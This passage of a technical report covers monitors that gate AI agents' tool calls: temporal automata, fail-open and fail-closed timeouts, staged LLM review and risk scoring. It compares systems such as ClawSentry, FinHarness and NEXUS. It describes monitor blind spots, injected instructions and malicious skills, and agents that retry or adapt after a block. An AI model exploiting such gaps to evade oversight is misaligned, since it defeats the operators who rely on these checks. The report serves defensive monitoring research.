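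Ferrando solves this by judging only the pending call, given what has happened so far. An automaton can look up the state that the call would lead to, and stay in its current state if the gate blocks the call, as Praetor does. If the gate releases the call, the automaton moves only once the call has succeeded, so an approval request that ends in an error doesn't count as an approval. A second monitor can keep a permanent record of the attempts for investigators.

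Blocked attempts can still affect a rule with a window. In one of Ferrando's tests, an approval is valid for six steps, and every attempt counts as a step even if the gate blocks it. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden call therefore uses up the six steps and loses its approval.

### When no verdict arrives

A gate needs a policy for calls on which the monitor crashes or times out. It can fail open and release the call, which breaks the fourth condition, or fail closed and block the call, which means a broken monitor can stop all of an operator's agents.

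Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can consult an outside monitor before an agent acts. The monitor has one second to answer. According to Microsoft, the agent goes ahead if no answer arrives in that time, so the system fails open. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for one such monitor, describes a setting that lets the operator choose between allowing and blocking.

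An automaton on the same machine needs only a table lookup, so it will rarely time out, while a language model or a remote service is much more likely to. ClawSentry, Wang and colleagues' system for predicting the effects of actions, therefore falls back on the verdict of its fixed rules if its language-model review fails. It still blocks any call that needed the review.

The same choice arises when a monitor flags a call for human review and no reviewer is available. Jia and colleagues ran the open-source guard LlamaFirewall on their financial agent. It never blocked a call outright, but it often flagged calls for review. When they treated these flags only as warnings, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of harmless requests. Treating every flag as a block would have cut these figures to 5.6% and 26.2%. They calculated the second pair of figures from the logs of the first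 run, so only the policy differed.

A missed event can also cause problems after the call ends, because it may leave the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of sync when it misses an event. The operator could then replay the full log through the automaton to recover the right state.

### New tools and new rules

Replaying the log also helps when an operator changes a rule during a long run. The old automaton's state may have no counterpart in the new one, but running the new automaton on the recorded calls puts it in the correct state.

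New tools are harder to handle because a mapping that doesn't cover a tool will usually label its calls o. The operator can hold calls to unlisted tools until someone has assigned them symbols. This is inconvenient if tools change every week, but Praetor, which learns its profile from recorded runs, also broke many harmless tasks after a change of tools.

In Ferrando's example, an agent handles technical incidents with six guarded tools. Turning its calls into symbols takes 57 lines of code, classifying reports takes another 15, and connecting the temporal monitor takes 76. A new rule needs no change to the agent's software if the system already records the information the rule uses, but may need one otherwise. The software checks that the configuration is well formed, but a person has to check that the symbols still contain enough information for the rule.

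New tasks need less work if the rules stay the same, because each task can have its own copy of the automaton's state.

### Two monitors on seven paths

Ferrando tested two monitors together on this incident agent. The temporal monitor requires any repair to come within six steps after an approval and within three steps after a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system). It also rejects any report that another program has marked as secret, without reading the report itself. The content monitor reads the report's text and destination but has no record of earlier calls.

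Scripts took the agent through seven paths with 34 tool calls, of which six were unsafe.

| Unsafe request | Temporal monitor | Content monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without an approval | Blocks | Misses |
| Repair with an approval that is too old | Blocks | Misses |
| Report to a forbidden destination | Misses | Blocks |
| Report with a secret | Blocks | Blocks |
| Report with a secret, wrongly marked as harmless | Misses | Blocks |
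| Report with a secret, followed by an acceptable report | Blocks | Blocks |

Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they let none through. No combination blocked any of the 28 safe requests. In the last path, the acceptable report went out even though the gate had just blocked the one before it.

Ferrando built the paths to need both monitors, so the result is weak evidence of how often either would fail in real use. It does show that an automaton can keep track of order while another program reads the text. Ferrando also compared the temporal monitor with a separately written checker on all 1,554 sequences of one to four symbols, and the two agreed at every step. Another 35 cases, which tested the limits of six and three steps, also produced no errors.

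Monitoring adds little delay. With the gate in place, a tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without a monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. A complete single-step workflow went from 0.22 milliseconds to 1.33 once Ferrando had connected the system and one monitor. This sixfold increase is small next to a language-model call, which can take a second. The monitors in this measurement returned a fixed answer immediately, so the times don't include the computation a real monitor would do. That computation takes very little time for an automaton, but it may be most of the delay for a monitor on another server.

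### From a score to a slower review

A partial-match score lets a gate do more than allow or block each call. The gate can release calls with low scores and pass the rest to a language model, which can pass the doubtful ones to a person.

In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, the five general rules would flag about 2,900 harmless runs a day at the AgentDojo rates. If a language model then reviewed only the flagged runs and matched the rates that AlignmentCheck achieved with Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagging 88.3% of harmful runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, people would have about 110 false alarms a day to check. One alarm in 180 would be true, compared with one in 4,200 without the review, but recall would fall from 70% to 62%. These estimates assume that the two stages make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because both may flag the same unusual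 but legitimate payment.

The second stage can't catch a harmful run that the first stage didn't flag, so the first threshold should be low. How low depends on how many reviews the operator can handle.

ClawSentry scores every event by the danger of the tool and command, the sensitivity of the target, the agent's trust level and signs of injected instructions. The score also rises after earlier high-risk decisions in the same session. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, a language model reviews the unclear ones, and an agent with read-only tools investigates the cases that remain. In 300 test runs, the rules processed 8,310 events, of which 1,036 (12.5%) went to the language model and 114 (1.4%) to the investigating agent.

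Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Depending on the agent, the attacks succeeded in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases without ClawSentry and in 9.1% to 15.0% with it. On 58 harmless tasks with harmless skills, agents completed 98.7% with ClawSentry, compared with 100% without it. When a skill was malicious, the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's own task fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points with ClawSentry.

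Much of this protection comes from reviewing each package before the agent first uses it. In a smaller test, removing that review raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 23.7%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that staged review is practical than that scoring tool calls prevents attacks.

FinHarness, by Jia and colleagues, comes closer to a partial-match score. It uses rules to give each call a risk between 0 and 1, such as 0.60 for a critical change without an earlier check, and adds up the risks of the last five calls. If the sum is above 1, GPT-4o judges the call. Otherwise, the cheaper GPT-4o mini does. Five calls with a risk of 0.22 each add up to 1.10, so GPT-4o judges the fifth even though none of them looks dangerous on its own.

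| Setting | Successful attacks | Harmless requests approved | Calls judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 38.3% | 41.1% | none |
| GPT-4o judges calls when the sum is above 1 | 15.0% | 39.3% | 138 |
| GPT-4o judges every call | 8.4% | 37.4% | 646 |

The scoring avoided nearly four-fifths of the calls to GPT-4o, but seven more attacks succeeded. It did not pick out the attacks, since it sent GPT-4o 19.8% of the tool calls in attacked runs and 20.3% of those in harmless runs. Choosing a fifth of the tool calls at random might have worked about as well. Before relying on a score to route calls, an operator can check for this problem by comparing the two shares on recorded runs.

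A score can also determine how the monitor responds. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's planned calls before any of them runs. The system can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. If the plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the system blocks it when the plan's learned risk score is at least 0.75 and asks the user when the score is lower. It always blocks a plan with two critical violations.

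On 128 artificial plans, the score raised the share of correct responses from 36.7% to 64.1% by turning 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, all of them correct. It did not help NEXUS detect more unsafe plans, since the rules alone had the same F1 of 0.949. On R-Judge, F1 rose from 0.849 to 0.861, but the gain seems to come from an extra rule about permanent changes rather than the score.

NEXUS had an F1 of 0.591 on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often need the same tools. The benchmark is evenly split between the two, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would have scored higher, at 0.667.

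Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 difficult plans without using the vocabulary of their rules. NEXUS chose the right response for 43.5% of them and GPT-4o for 55.5%. However, NEXUS took 0.205 milliseconds per plan, while GPT-4o took about 1,200. NEXUS asked the user to confirm 121 of the 200 plans, but asking was the right response for only 48 of those. NEXUS supports only seven tools, so a real office would have to extend it before using it.

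The most relevant NEXUS result for sequence monitoring comes from 120 artificial sessions, including 95 in which harm builds up over several turns. Without memory of earlier turns, NEXUS missed the critical turn in all 95. When NEXUS tracked what the agent had accessed, which permissions it had used and how often it had tried something unsafe, it caught all 95 and raised no alarm on the 25 harmless sessions. With so few harmless sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

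### What developers do in 2026

People may stop reading approval requests closely if the monitor sends them every doubtful call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this happening to users who got too many requests. Auto mode has a model review the calls instead.

The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test of this review on 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. If errors were independent, about 18% of harmless 50-call runs would have at least one false alarm under the full process, and nearly all would with the first stage alone.

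Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports research suggesting that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than asking users each time. The research used sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. If users choose auto mode for different kinds of work, that may explain part of the difference.

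By October, OpenAI's system had more stages than the one it described in March. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The system is meant to let people step in before an incident gets worse. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

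Microsoft Copilot Studio lets customers choose their own monitor. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio sends the relevant data for each proposed tool call to the external monitor and receives a decision to allow or block the call. An automaton could serve as this monitor if it stored its state between requests.

### Agents that adapt

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A monitor's results on old recordings may therefore poorly predict its results on newer agents, and replaying more of the same recordings will not reveal the difference.

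In a replayed log, the agent makes the same calls whatever the monitor does. In a deployed system, the agent might try something else after a block, and an attacker who knew the rule might plan differently from the start. Recall on a replayed log is therefore the share of attacks the monitor catches when nobody has adapted them to it. The share it would catch after adaptation cannot be calculated from the log.

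ClawSentry's live tests give a rough indication of the size of the effect. The attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 19.3% when the system ran without its memory of refused effects, a difference of about four cases out of nearly 60. A replay could not have shown this difference, because a log recorded without a gate contains no attempts that follow a refusal.

These agents were reacting to refusals, but the attacks came from benchmarks that were not designed with ClawSentry in mind. Jia and colleagues likewise caution that their results do not apply to an attacker who knows their rules and thresholds. Measuring adaptation requires live runs in which the agent and the people testing it can respond to the monitor. An operator who later changes the rule has to repeat these runs.
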